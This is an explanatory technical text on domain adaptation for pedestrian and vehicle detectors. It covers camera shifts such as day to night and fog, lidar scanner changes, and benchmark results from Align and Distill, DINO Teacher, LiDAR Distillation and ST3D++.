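Most of the experiments so far took their labelled and unlabelled images from the same dataset. In the running example, the labelled images come from clear days and the unlabelled ones from night and fog. Domain adaptation offers several ways to use the unlabelled images, and which is likely to help depends on what differs between the two sets.

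### What can change

Deshmukh and colleagues find that most feature-alignment and image-translation methods target changes in appearance. Statisticians call such a change covariate shift if the correct labels for any given image stay the same.

Label shift may also occur, for example if the clear-day images come from quiet suburbs and the night images from a busy city centre.

A detector also learns where objects usually appear, how large they are and what surrounds them. In an old town with narrow streets, pedestrians may be closer to the car and more often half hidden by parked vehicles. These changes in layout affect where the detector finds objects and how it classifies them.

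Finally, annotators have different habits. One team may draw tight boxes and another loose ones, or one may label a cyclist "rider" and another "person". A detector can then score lower on a new dataset without making any mistake that would affect how a car drives.

Common benchmarks mix these changes in different ways. Lavoie, Mahmoud and Waslander (2025), in *Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection*, use the street scenes of Cityscapes as the source and three targets:

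| Target | Training images | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Foggy Cityscapes | 8,925 | Artificial fog; the scenes, objects and labels stay the same |
| BDD100K, daytime only | 36,728 | Camera and location, with little change in weather |
| ACDC | 400 per condition | Real fog, night, rain or snow, as well as camera and location |

The scores below are mAP on a 100-point scale and count a box as correct at an overlap of at least 0.5.

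### Translating the images

Image translation gives the labelled images the look of the target. Kay, Haucke and colleagues (2024), in *Align and Distill*, describe a version that uses a pair of image generators, such as a CycleGAN. In the running example, it would work like this:

1. Engineers train the generators on clear-day and night images, which need not show the same places.
2. One generator turns each labelled clear-day image into a night-like version.
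3. The objects have not moved, so the engineers keep the original boxes.
4. They train the detector on the night-like images with those boxes.

The other generator can give real night images a daytime look, which may make them easier for a teacher with daytime training to label.

Image translation changes only appearance. A daytime image translated to night still has daytime levels of traffic and pedestrians. The generator can also make mistakes, such as darkening a pedestrian until nothing is visible. The pedestrian's bounding box remains, so the detector learns to report a person in a patch that looks empty. Kay and colleagues found that the results of one translation method varied between datasets because some kinds of image are harder to generate than others.

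### Aligning the features

Adversarial feature alignment changes the network's internal description of the images, not the images themselves. An early example is DA Faster R-CNN (2018), which builds on the two-stage detector Faster R-CNN. The detector's first stage proposes boxes that may contain an object, and the second classifies each box and adjusts its edges.

DA Faster R-CNN adds domain classifiers, small networks that try to tell from the features whether an image came from the source or the target. One works on the features of the whole image and another on the features of each proposed box. The loss for a domain classifier D is:

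L = −(1/B) Σᵢ [yᵢ log D(zᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − D(zᵢ))]

Here B is the number of examples in a batch, zᵢ is the features of example i, and yᵢ is 1 for the source and 0 for the target. D(zᵢ) is the estimated probability that the example came from the source. If D gives a clear-day source image a probability of 0.9, that image contributes −log 0.9, or about 0.11. If D can't separate the domains and outputs 0.5 for every example, the loss is about 0.69.

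Training updates the domain classifier to lower its loss and the feature extractor to raise that same loss. The detection loss on labelled source images keeps the features useful for detecting objects. If training succeeds, day and night images have similar features, and the part of the detector that learned from day labels can work on both.

These methods only require the overall feature distributions to agree, so the features of a night pedestrian could match those of a day lamp post instead of a day pedestrian. Deshmukh and colleagues add that aligning whole images often makes objects and background more alike, which lowers recall.

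### Self-training across domains

The teacher-student methods described earlier also work across domains, but the teacher's initial labels come from conditions that differ from the target domain. Training therefore begins with a "burn-in" on labelled source images alone. Each later batch combines labelled source images with pseudo-labelled target images.

Kay and colleagues compared ways of updating the teacher on Foggy Cityscapes. A basic detector without adaptation scored 51.9. The score was 52.9 with pseudo-labels from a fixed teacher, 53.8 when the student served as its own teacher, and 63.5 when the teacher's weights were a running average of the student's.

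The labelled source images remain important after the burn-in. When Kay and colleagues removed them at that point, the score fell from 64.5 to 59.3, about what a well-trained detector scored on this test without adaptation.

Source-free adaptation doesn't use the detector's original training images. A company that sells a detector may be unable to share them, for example for privacy reasons. Without true labels to correct the pseudo-labels, errors can spread quickly. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Periodically Exchange Teacher-Student for Source-Free Object Detection* that when a single teacher collapses under domain shift, the student's performance also falls drastically. Updating the teacher slowly doesn't fully solve this problem. He, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Dual Rate Dynamic Teacher for Source Free Domain Adaptive Object Detection* that the teacher's running average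 lags behind what the student has newly learned about the target domain.

Test-time adaptation adjusts the detector while it is in use. It might recalculate the averages the network uses to normalise its features, or take a small training step on each new image. This requires no stored recordings of fog, but nobody can test the changed detector before the car relies on it.

### A bound on the target error

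The best-known theory of adaptation comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns a classifier h that gives each input a yes-or-no label, such as "pedestrian" or "not pedestrian" for a patch of an image:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

- ε_T(h) is the classifier's error rate in the target, which the engineers want to know.
- ε_S(h) is its error rate in the source, which they can measure with their labels.
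- d(S, T) is the divergence between the domains. Half of it is the largest difference, over all pairs of candidate classifiers, between how often the pair disagrees in the source and how often it disagrees in the target.
- λ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single candidate can achieve.

Suppose the classifier is wrong on 4% of clear-day patches. The pair of candidates whose disagreement rate changes most between day and night disagrees on 5% of clear-day patches and 20% of night patches, so half the divergence is 15 points. The candidate with the lowest combined error is wrong on 2% by day and 5% at night, so λ is 7 points. The night error is then at most 4 + 15 + 7 = 26%, and it could be much lower.

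The proof compares h with that best candidate. The night error of h is at most the best candidate's night error plus the share of night patches on which the two disagree. That share is at most 15 percentage points higher than the share by day. By day, the two can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so the daytime share is at most the sum of their day errors. Adding these terms gives the bound.

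Engineers can estimate the divergence without target labels, because they can measure how much candidates disagree on unlabelled images. When the number of images is limited, the theorem adds a term for sampling error, which shrinks with more images. λ is harder to estimate, because it depends on target labels that the engineers don't have.

Feature alignment is meant to reduce the divergence, but it can raise λ undetected. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues give an example with points on a line in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019). Source points are spread evenly between −1 and 0 and are positive above −½. Target points are spread evenly between 1 and 2 and are positive below 1½. The rule "positive between −½ and 1½" classifies every point in both domains correctly, so λ is zero.

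Shifting the source points up by 1 and the target points down by 1 aligns the two sets perfectly, because both then lie evenly between 0 and 1. But the positive source points are now in the upper half and the positive target points in the lower half, so any label a classifier gives a position is right in one domain and wrong in the other. Its error rates in the two domains always add up to 100%, and λ rises from 0 to 1.

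Deshmukh and colleagues give several reasons why the bound does not carry over directly to detectors. A detector outputs a set of boxes, and mAP depends on how all of them rank, so mAP isn't an average of separate errors. The theorem also assumes that the classifier's inputs come from a fixed distribution, but a detector's second stage receives boxes that the first stage selects, and training changes that selection. If the first stage produces no box around a pedestrian, the classification error does not include that pedestrian.

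### When pedestrians are more common in the target

Perfect alignment has a cost whenever class frequencies differ. Suppose pedestrians make up 10% of the examples in the source and 30% in the target, and their features have exactly the same distribution in both domains. The classifier has only the features to work with, so it must label the same share of examples "pedestrian" in each domain. If that share is p, then:

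Source error ≥ |p − 10%|

Target error ≥ |30% − p|

Source error + target error ≥ 20 percentage points

A classifier that makes no errors in the source labels 10% of examples as pedestrians (p = 10%). It labels the same share in the target, where 30 of every 100 examples are pedestrians, so it misses at least 20 of those 30. Setting p to 30% could remove the errors in the target but would produce at least 20 false pedestrians in every 100 source examples.

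*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) proves the equivalent result for groups of people. At least one group's error rate must be half the difference or more, which is 10 points here. Zhao and colleagues proved a looser limit for domain adaptation, which is only about 2 points in this example but also covers partly aligned features. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls methods that align features while minimising source error "fundamentally flawed" when class frequencies differ.

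Zhao and colleagues also tested alignment on three collections of digit images that differ in how often each digit appears. Accuracy on the target images rose within about ten iterations, then slowly declined while accuracy on the source images kept improving. Engineers without target labels could not have seen the decline, so they would not have known when to stop training.

One remedy is to weight the source examples so that their class frequencies match the target's, but this requires estimating the target's frequencies. Qiang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Transferability and Discriminability of Repersentation Learning in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, loosen the alignment instead. Their distance measure is zero whenever the target's features fall within the source's distribution, even if the proportions differ. They also prove that alignment and low source error together guarantee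 well-separated classes only in the source. Separating the target's classes requires an extra training term on target images, such as a loss on pseudo-labels.

Foggy Cityscapes can't test how well a method handles label shift, because its source and target images contain the same objects. A method could do well on it and still miss many pedestrians in a busier city.

### Objects that the first stage never offers

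In a two-stage detector, recall is the product of two shares:

Recall = share of objects with a proposed box × share of those objects that the second stage reports

Suppose a night test set contains 100 pedestrians, and the first stage proposes boxes around 70 of them. If the second stage reports 90% of these, the detector finds 63. Even a perfect second stage would find only 70, so the miss rate cannot fall below 30%. If the first stage instead proposed boxes around 90 pedestrians and the second stage still reported 90% of them, the detector would find 81.

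Methods that adapt only the later stages therefore assume that the first stage works about as well in the target domain as in the source domain. Aligning the shared features can improve or degrade both stages. Deshmukh and colleagues extend the argument to detectors without a separate proposal stage, where a fixed grid of boxes or a set of learned queries takes the place of that stage.

It helps to test the detector's stages separately, because an improvement in one stage can offset a failure in another and leave the mean average precision (mAP) unchanged. Engineers can measure how many real objects have a proposed box, how accurately the detector classifies objects when given the correct boxes, and how far its matched boxes are from the true positions. All these tests need at least a small labelled set from the target domain.

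Ordinary self-training has trouble with the same objects, because a pedestrian gets no pseudo-label if the teacher model never proposes a box around them.

### Align and Distill: how much does adaptation add?

Kay and colleagues found that many published comparisons between adapted detectors and baselines were unfair. The adapted detectors had learned from strongly altered images and used averaged weights, while the baselines often had neither advantage. By 2023, such comparisons had suggested that adaptation could double a detector's score in the target domain, and some adapted detectors had seemed to beat an "oracle", a detector trained on target labels.

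Neither technique needs target images, so Kay and colleagues also applied both to the baselines. On Foggy Cityscapes, this raised the score of the detector trained only on source images, none of them foggy, by 7.2 points. The oracle gained 2.6 points.

| Training, tested on Foggy Cityscapes | mAP |
|---|---|
| Source images only, basic baseline | 51.9 |
| Source images only, fair baseline | 59.1 |
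| With feature alignment | 61.7 |
| With self-training | 63.7 |
| With both | 63.9 |

Using self-training and alignment together appears to add 12 points over the basic baseline, but the gain over the fair baseline is 4.8 points. Adding alignment to self-training accounts for only 0.2 of those 4.8 points.

Kay and colleagues then rebuilt five published methods with the same network, pretraining and image size. None beat a fair oracle on any of the three datasets, and several did worse than a fair source-only detector. All five did worse than the source-only detector when adapting from video-game images (Sim10k) to Cityscapes, with cars as the only class.

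Earlier comparisons of these methods were unreliable. For example, published results put Adaptive Teacher 3.3 points ahead of MIC on Foggy Cityscapes, but the two papers had used different labels for the test images. With the same labels, the published MIC model was better. When Kay and colleagues rebuilt both methods in the same software, Adaptive Teacher was clearly ahead on an older network, but the gap was smaller on a modern one.

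The third dataset, CFC-DAOD, is new and consists of sonar images of migrating salmon. The detector has to adapt from one river location to another. Kay and colleagues added 168,000 boxes in 29,000 frames from the second location. This makes the dataset much larger than Cityscapes, which has 32,000 objects in 3,500 images. The ranking of methods changed again. Aligning the features of whole images raised the basic baseline's score from 51.9 to 55.8 on artificial fog but lowered it from 65.8 to 65.2 on the sonar images.

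The paper's own method, ALDI++, does not use feature alignment. It uses strong alterations and averaged weights from the burn-in onwards, trains on equal numbers of source and target images, and trains the student directly on the teacher's scores instead of on pseudo-labels above a threshold. Learning from the scores made little difference by itself (64.0 against 63.7). In a separate test, the improved burn-in added 4.7 points compared with no burn-in and cut training time to a tenth.

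ALDI++ beat the next-best method by 3.5 points on artificial fog, 5.7 on the video-game test and 0.6 on the salmon. It came within 0.4 points of the oracle on artificial fog and 0.9 on the salmon. It was also the only method to beat the fair baseline on the video-game test.

Adaptation helps less with a stronger network. When Kay and colleagues replaced the standard network with a vision transformer, only ALDI++ and MIC still beat the fair baseline on artificial fog. ALDI++ raised the transformer's score from 81.7 to 81.8 on the video-game test and from 69.0 to 71.1 on the salmon test, where the oracle scored 76.7. Choosing a better network often improved results more than adapting a weaker one.

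Even the fair results are probably optimistic. Kay and colleagues acknowledge that they used labelled target images to choose settings and which version of a model to keep, as did all earlier researchers in the field. The engineers in the running example have no such labels, so they should treat these scores as upper limits.

### Foundation models as teachers

Vision foundation models are large pretrained networks such as DINOv2 and SAM. They are usually too slow to run in a car, but engineers can use them to label recordings for training a smaller detector. They were trained on far more than clear-day driving, so they may recognise objects that an ordinary teacher model misses.

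Lavoie and colleagues do this with a method called DINO Teacher:

1. They take the largest version of DINOv2, with 1.1 billion parameters, and freeze its weights.
2. They add a detection head and train only this part on labelled source images.
3. The resulting model labels every target image once, and they keep boxes with scores of at least 0.8.
4. They train a small student on the source labels and these pseudo-labels.

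The teacher is not updated from the student, which breaks the loop that causes confirmation bias. However, the teacher's mistakes remain, and the student can still copy them.

The student also learns to match the features that a smaller, frozen DINOv2 produces for the same image patch. Unlike adversarial alignment, this doesn't force the two domains to have the same overall feature distribution, so the label-shift limit doesn't necessarily apply.

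When a detector was adapted from Cityscapes to BDD100K, the new pseudo-labels improved its score much more than the new alignment did. With an ordinary teacher and adversarial alignment, the detector scored 31.8. Changing only the alignment raised this to 35.3, changing only the teacher raised it to 46.8, and changing both raised it to 47.8.

The size of the gain depended on the student:

| Student network | Source images only | Ordinary teacher | DINO Teacher |
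|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 29.1 | 30.1 | 47.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 37.9 | 42.7 | 52.5 |
| ViT-S | 43.9 | 47.1 | 53.9 |

DINO Teacher adds 18.7 points to the weakest student and 10.0 to the strongest. The smaller gain for the strongest student agrees with what Kay and colleagues found, but 10 points is still a large improvement, and Lavoie and colleagues used averaged weights for their baselines too.

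Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Semantically Compatible Knowledge Distillation for Cross-Domain Object Detection with Vision Foundation Models* that a teacher built on a foundation model can still miss objects in the target domain if its detection head has learned only from source labels. Their system, SLE-T, adds local texture features from an older kind of network to DINOv2 and matches the resolution of its features to the student's.

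With this addition, the DINOv2 version with 86 million parameters became a better teacher on artificial fog than the version with 1.1 billion, scoring 59.9 against 57.0. Training it for the BDD100K test took about 6 hours instead of 26. The best student reached 57.6 on artificial fog and 48.6 on BDD100K. Combining pseudo-labels with feature alignment lowered the student's score on artificial fog from 57.4 to 56.0, so the two methods can interfere with each other.

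In *Expert-Teacher-Student Collaborative Learning for Domain Adaptive Object Detection*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) combine a foundation model with an ordinary averaged teacher because the two make different mistakes. In their examples, the ordinary teacher mistook a mirror reflection for a real object, but the foundation model did not. The ordinary teacher, which had adapted to the target domain, detected distant cars in dense fog that the foundation model missed.

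Grounding DINO is a model that finds objects from text descriptions. Without training on the benchmark's street scenes, its larger version scored only 41.5 in the densest artificial fog. A smaller version missed objects in the fog, reported people in advertisements and labelled riders as "person". The last two errors partly reflect annotation practice, since some datasets label people in advertisements as people.

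Training a related model on clear Cityscapes images fixed many of these problems and brought its score to 63.4 on Foggy Cityscapes, without any foggy training images. Zhang and colleagues' adapted student scored 57.6, but it is a much smaller network. The 63.4 is an average, and scores varied widely with object size. For people, the score was 97.8 when they appeared large in the image and 44.2 when they appeared small, as distant pedestrians do.

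Cui and colleagues' night results show that the average over classes can be misleading. The team used 1,916 labelled day images and 7,663 unlabelled night images from TDND, a driving dataset that includes glare, heavy rain and snow.

| Method | mAP | Score for people |
|---|---|---|
| CoS, designed for night | 42.2 | 49.3 |
| DeT, designed for night | 46.7 | 48.3 |
| Cui and colleagues' student | 50.9 | 45.6 |
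| Its foundation-model teacher | 52.2 | 45.3 |
| A smaller foundation model | 50.7 | 50.4 |

The student has a higher overall score than both earlier methods but a lower score for people. Its teacher is also weak on people, and a smaller model from the same family scores higher on them. Choosing a teacher by mAP alone would therefore have meant choosing the worse one for pedestrians.

A few labelled target images can improve the teacher as well as the student. In *Adapt, Label, Distill*, the teacher is SAM 3, whose accuracy without further training varied widely between domains. Training SAM 3 on the labelled target images first helped most in the domains where it had been weakest. Because this method needs target labels, it is not unsupervised adaptation.

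Foundation models may also help when the source images are unavailable. *Towards Unbiased Source-Free Object Detection via Vision Foundation Models* (2026) reports that detectors adapted without them tend to stay biased towards the source domain, and adds a foundation model's features to the detector to counter this. For machines with little computing power, it offers a version that learns from the foundation model during training but runs without it.

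### Artificial fog and real fog

Foggy Cityscapes adds fog at three densities to clear photographs, using a map of the distance to every point in each scene. The objects, camera and labels are identical in the clear and foggy versions, so any loss of accuracy must come from the fog. Researchers can also see how the loss grows with density.

Synthetic fog changes only the appearance of an image, and it reproduces only part of the change in appearance that real fog causes. Adding fog to a photograph of a dry day does not add the lit headlamps, wet roads and drops on the lens that often come with real fog. Lavoie and colleagues call the shift from clear images to synthetic fog relatively easy, because the same procedure creates all the fog and the labels don't change.

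ACDC allows a comparison with real conditions. Lavoie and colleagues report these results for a ResNet-50 student:

| Training | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes labels only | 61.2 | 19.7 | 37.0 | 46.3 |
| ACDC labels only | 48.6 | 24.6 | 30.5 | 46.0 |
| Adaptive Teacher, no ACDC labels | 62.2 | 29.5 | 37.7 | 55.2 |
| DINO Teacher, no ACDC labels | 68.6 | 36.4 | 39.0 | 56.8 |
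| Cityscapes and ACDC labels | 70.3 | 37.2 | 44.0 | 57.5 |

Adaptive Teacher gained only 1 point in real fog. On artificial fog, its published score is 50.9, about 11 points above the 40.1 that Zhang and colleagues measured for a similar detector without adaptation. This comparison is rough because the networks and training differ between the two tests, but a large gain on artificial fog doesn't guarantee one in real fog.

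DINO Teacher did much better. In fog, at night and in snow, it came within 2 points of a student trained with all the labels. Night remains by far the hardest condition. Even the student trained with all the labels scored only 37.2 at night, perhaps because 400 training images are too few.

The real-fog results are uncertain. When Zhang and colleagues reran DINO Teacher, it scored 62.0 in real fog, below the published 68.6. Their smaller batches and slightly smaller images may explain some of the difference. SLE-T scored 66.3 in the same set-up, so it beats their run of DINO Teacher but not the published result.

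The fog test set contains only 100 images, and mAP gives a rare class as much weight as a common one. One version of SLE-T scored a perfect 100 for buses in fog, which probably means the test set includes very few of them. A few buses can therefore shift the overall score by several points even if the detector finds pedestrians no better or worse. That version scored 64.9 for people, compared with 59.9 for Zhang and colleagues' run of DINO Teacher.

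## What changes when the sensor itself changes?

A laser scanner, or lidar, avoids much of the night problem in the running example because it supplies its own light. It sends out laser pulses, times their reflections and records each reflection as a 3D point. In *A Survey on Deep Domain Adaptation for LiDAR Perception*, Triess, Dreissig and colleagues (2021) consider the change from day to night unimportant for lidar, although fog and rain still scatter the pulses. But scanners differ from one another much more than cameras do. If a company changes the scanner on its cars, the same pedestrian in the same street produces a different set of points.

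### Points on a pedestrian

Most scanners on cars spin a column of lasers, called beams, through a full circle, with each beam at a fixed vertical angle. A scanner with more beams usually puts more points on an object, but the number of points also depends on the angle between neighbouring beams. Tsai, Berrio and colleagues (2023) argue in *MS3D++* that this angle matters more than the number of beams, because 32 beams in a narrow field of view can be as dense as 64 in a wide one.

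The number of points on a person is roughly:

N ≈ (B / V) · (P / 360) · a · b

B is the number of beams, V is the vertical field of view in degrees, and P is the number of points per beam in one turn. a and b are the person's height and width as angles seen from the scanner. A person 1.7 m tall and 0.5 m wide at a distance of 20 m covers about 4.9° by 1.4°. *LiDAR Distillation* (Wei, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gives the scanner figures for three driving datasets, and the last three columns are calculated from these figures.

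| Dataset | Beams | Field of view | Points per beam | Beams on the person at 20 m | Points at 20 m | Points at 40 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 64 | 20.0° | 2,258 | 15.6 | 140 | 35 |
| KITTI | 64 | 26.8° | 1,863 | 11.6 | 86 | 22 |
| nuScenes | 32 | 40.0° | 1,084 | 3.9 | 17 | 4 |

The calculation assumes evenly spaced beams, which real scanners don't have, but the ratios are realistic. *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports about ten times as many points per car in Waymo as in nuScenes. Doubling the distance halves an object's angular width and height, so only a quarter of the points remain. At 40 m, the nuScenes scanner provides four points for distinguishing a pedestrian from a post.

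Mounting height changes which part of a nearby person the scanner captures. Waymo's main scanner has a vertical field of view from 17.6° below the horizontal to 2.4° above it. Mounted 2 m above the road, it covers a person 3 m away from a height of 1.05 m to 2.13 m, so the scan shows the chest and head but no legs. Mounted at 1 m, it covers 0.05 m to 1.13 m and misses the head. Waymo's cars carry four more scanners, which help cover such blind spots.

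Height also affects what an object hides. *MR-LiDAR* (2026) reports that raising a roadside scanner from 1.5 to 2.5 m shortened a passing car's shadow on the ground from about 10 m to 4.6 m. The higher scanner also recorded fewer points on the car at close range, but almost the same number far away.

Finally, the scan pattern depends on how the vehicle combines and corrects its measurements. Some vehicles merge data from several scanners or from successive rotations of one scanner. If the software doesn't correct for the vehicle's movement during a rotation, objects appear distorted. *Towards Cross-Platform Generalization* (2026), which transfers detectors trained on car scans to drones and four-legged robots, adds artificial jitter to the training scans to prepare the detectors for different patterns of motion.

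### How much a detector loses

Tsai and colleagues trained the same detectors on different datasets and tested them without adaptation. The table shows one detector's average precision for pedestrians, where a three-dimensional box counts as correct if its overlap is 0.5 or more. Lyft is another American driving dataset, recorded with 40-beam and 64-beam scanners.

| Trained on | Tested on | 0–30 m | 30–50 m | 50–80 m |
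|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Waymo | 75.9 | 68.1 | 53.0 |
| nuScenes | Waymo | 14.9 | 4.6 | 0.7 |
| nuScenes | nuScenes | 42.2 | 14.8 | 1.4 |
| Waymo | nuScenes | 24.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Lyft | Lyft | 53.9 | 33.1 | 17.5 |
| Waymo | Lyft | 55.7 | 33.2 | 20.7 |

More points per person do not help a detector trained on sparser scans. The detector trained on nuScenes does worse on Waymo's dense scans than on nuScenes's own sparse ones. Moving a detector from Waymo to Lyft does not lower its scores, but moving from Lyft to Waymo cut pedestrian scores by 42 to 67%, depending on the detector. The datasets also differ in cities, weather and labelling rules, so the scanner can't account for all of these losses.

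Wei and colleagues isolated the effect of the scanner by deleting beams from KITTI's test scans and testing a detector that had trained on all 64 beams. The scores below are for cars of moderate difficulty.

| Test scans | No adaptation | Self-training (ST3D) | LiDAR Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 beams | 65.9 | 57.6 | 70.2 |
| 32 beams, half the points in each | 57.8 | 53.3 | 67.0 |
| 16 beams | 47.5 | 42.4 | 59.9 |
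| 16 beams, half the points in each | 38.8 | 37.0 | 55.2 |

Self-training made the detector worse every time, which Wei and colleagues attribute mainly to the difference in density.

### Resampling the scan

LiDAR Distillation instead makes the labelled scans resemble those of the new scanner. For a move from Waymo to nuScenes, it works as follows:

1. A clustering program sorts the points of each Waymo scan into beams by their vertical angle.
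2. The engineers work out how many beams the nuScenes scanner would have in Waymo's field of view. It has 32 beams over 40°, so it would have 16 over 20°.
3. They delete beams in two stages, from 64 to 32 to 16, and at the end also delete about half the points in each remaining beam.
4. At each stage, they train a student on the thinned scans with the original boxes. The student also learns to reproduce the internal features that a teacher computes from the denser version.

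In the worked example, thinning leaves 3.9 beams and about 17 points on the pedestrian at 20 m, as with the real nuScenes scanner.

The method raised the score for cars on nuScenes from 17.2 to 22.9, but the adapted detector's score on Waymo fell from 54.0 to 40.0. A company with both scanners on the road would therefore need two detectors. Adding invented points to the sparse scans doesn't work as well. In the KITTI test with 32 beams, the better of two such methods scored 62.6, below the 65.9 without adaptation.

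### Correcting object sizes

A scanner sees only the near side of a car, so a detector has to estimate the car's length from the cars in its training data. KITTI comes from Germany, where the best-selling car at the time was about 4 m long. In the United States it was a 5 m pickup truck. Wang and colleagues found that detectors trained on other datasets located KITTI's cars about as well as one trained on KITTI when the test required an overlap of only 0.4 between the predicted and true boxes. At the usual 0.7, they failed because their boxes were the wrong size.

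The correction needs only the average length, width and height of cars in the new country, which engineers could get from sales or registration records. They calculate the difference from the old averages, resize every labelled car in the training scans together with the points inside it, and retrain the detector. The scores below are for unobstructed cars within 30 m.

| Method | KITTI to Waymo | Waymo to KITTI |
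|---|---|---|
| No correction | 11.9 | 13.1 |
| Adding the difference to the detector's boxes | 16.2 | 3.9 |
| Resizing the training cars | 53.3 | 48.7 |
| Training on ten labelled target scenes | 70.9 | 67.0 |
| Training on the full target dataset | 85.3 | 82.5 |

Correcting the finished boxes works badly because the detector already adjusts their size a little, so applying the full size difference overcorrects. Ten labelled scenes helped more than the average sizes did, which suggests that the detector has to learn more than size.

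The benefit is less reliable for pedestrians and cyclists. In *ST3D++*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2021) applied the same correction when moving from Waymo to KITTI. It raised the pedestrian score from 43.1 to 50.4 but lowered the cyclist score from 43.8 to 41.4. Resizing the training objects at random, with no information about the target, gave smaller gains for cars and pedestrians but raised the cyclist score to 47.0.

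### Self-training over several frames

ST3D++ starts from this random resizing and then alternates between producing pseudo-labels and training on them. It treats boxes with scores of at least 0.6 as objects and those below 0.25 as background, and leaves the rest out of training. It keeps boxes from earlier rounds and deletes one only after it goes undetected for three rounds in a row.

ST3D++ raised the pedestrian score to 53.9 and the cyclist score to 53.4 when adapting a detector from Waymo to KITTI. A detector trained on KITTI's own labels scored only 41.3 for pedestrians, perhaps because KITTI has only 3,712 training scans. When adapting from Waymo to the sparser nuScenes, ST3D++ raised the pedestrian score only from 5.0 to 8.9, while training on nuScenes labels gave 18.9. Yang and colleagues explain that a detector trained on dense scans makes few confident predictions on sparse ones,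 so it produces too few good pseudo-labels.

Merging successive scans makes a sparse scanner look denser but blurs anything that moves. Yang and colleagues merged five nuScenes scans for training and tested on single KITTI scans. Before any self-training, the score for cars rose from 17.9 to 32.1 and the score for pedestrians fell from 34.6 to 24.7. A car keeps its shape between scans, whereas a walking person's arms and legs move. Tsai and colleagues merged scans in both training and testing and had better results, with pedestrian scores rising in 24 of 30 combinations of detector and datasets.

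MS3D++ uses several frames in two ways. First, it runs detectors trained on several datasets on different numbers of merged scans, because nobody can tell in advance which combination suits a new scanner. Second, after fusing the overlapping boxes, it tracks each object through the recording. If the detectors find a pedestrian just before and just after a frame but not in it, the track can supply the missing box. The system then trains a new set of detectors on the resulting pseudo-labels and repeats the process.

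### Labels from a stronger offline model

Engineers can also label laser recordings with a larger, slower detector, much as they use foundation models to label camera images. Tanaka, Tan and Yamashita (2025) tested this in *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection*, where they moved a detector from a robotaxi to a self-driving bus. The taxi has a 128-beam scanner on the roof and smaller ones around it, while the bus has its scanners at the front, rear and corners. Both vehicles drove in Japan, and the same labelling rules applied to both.

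| Training | mAP | Bus | Bicycle | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi labels only | 53.1 | 36.4 | 46.9 | 65.0 |
| Then automatic labels from the bus | 52.0 | 40.5 | 42.6 | 58.6 |
| Then 10% of the human labels from the bus | 61.8 | 70.9 | 53.2 | 64.5 |

The automatic labels improved the detection of buses but lowered the pedestrian score by more than 6 points. Updating only part of the network did not prevent this drop. Tanaka and colleagues think the offline model was poor at labelling small objects. Pedestrian detection had little room to improve in this case, because even using all the human labels from the bus left the score at 64.6.

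### A scanner on a bicycle

Automatic labels led to a very different result in the bicycle study, *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform*. Its platform carries two 128-beam scanners, mounted lower than a car's, and recorded streets and cycle paths in Munich. An extension of MS3D++ labelled 941 training frames without human correction. MS3D++ normally discards cyclists when it refines its labels, but the extension keeps them. Four detectors pretrained on nuScenes were then trained on these labels.

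The scores count a detection as correct if its centre lies within a set distance of the real object's centre. They are averaged over limits from 0.5 to 4 m, so they are not comparable with the overlap scores above.

| Detector | mAP before | mAP after | Pedestrians before | Pedestrians after | Cyclists before | Cyclists after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 48.4 | 71.8 | 27.9 | 59.7 | 48.9 | 74.4 |
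| SECOND-MH | 56.6 | 74.2 | 44.1 | 68.3 | 47.0 | 73.5 |
| TransFusion-L | 62.3 | 77.1 | 49.7 | 69.8 | 58.4 | 77.7 |
| VoxelNeXt | 63.5 | 77.2 | 51.8 | 70.5 | 59.5 | 77.7 |

The gains in mAP range from 13.7 to 23.4 points, and from 18.2 to 31.8 points for pedestrians and cyclists. All four detectors also outscored the labels they learned from, which scored 63.9. Most errors in the automatic labels were missing objects, and the detectors learned to find some of those objects anyway.

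The test labels may favour detectors trained on the program's automatic labels, because an annotator made them by correcting the boxes and classes in those automatic labels against camera images. Any object that both the program and the annotator missed would be absent from the test, and the annotator may have left a box where the program put it if it looked good enough. The annotator did make substantial changes, though, or the automatic labels would have scored far above 63.9. The test set is also small, with 86 frames from three 15-second recordings, so its 396 pedestrian boxes show many of the same people repeatedly.

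Some of the improvement may come from learning the new dataset's definitions. According to Tsai and colleagues, nuScenes has a class for bicycles, including parked ones, but none for cyclists. Detecting a parked bicycle is therefore correct in nuScenes but counts as an error in a test of cyclists.

Pedestrians remained the hardest class. Before adaptation, the detectors often mistook poles, plants and street furniture for people, and the low scanner makes this confusion more likely. Training removed most of these false alarms, but SECOND-MH and TransFusion-L still missed more pedestrians, while CenterPoint and VoxelNeXt found more but raised more false alarms. The test only covered distances up to 40 m.

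Two differences may explain why automatic labels helped on the bicycle but did harm on the bus. The bicycle's labels came from several detectors and from tracking, while the bus's came from one model. The bicycle's detectors also started with much lower pedestrian scores, so imperfect labels could still improve them. Before training, engineers can compare the automatic labels with the existing detector by scoring both on the same few hand-labelled scans, class by class.

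### From colour to thermal cameras

Switching to a different type of sensor changes the data even more. A thermal camera records the heat that objects give off, so a pedestrian can stand out on a cold night and fade into the background on a hot day. Some labels do not carry over at all. For example, a thermal image does not show the colour of a traffic light, so no adaptation method can recover it.

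Labelled infrared images are scarce, so researchers try to reuse labelled colour images. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) turns aerial colour images into artificial infrared ones and adds them to a vehicle detector's training set. It compares two kinds of image generator with plain greyscale conversion, and tests the detector on real infrared images from datasets not used to train the generators. Greyscale conversion is an important control because, if it helps as much as the generated images, the benefit comes from removing colour and not from anything the generator learned about heat.

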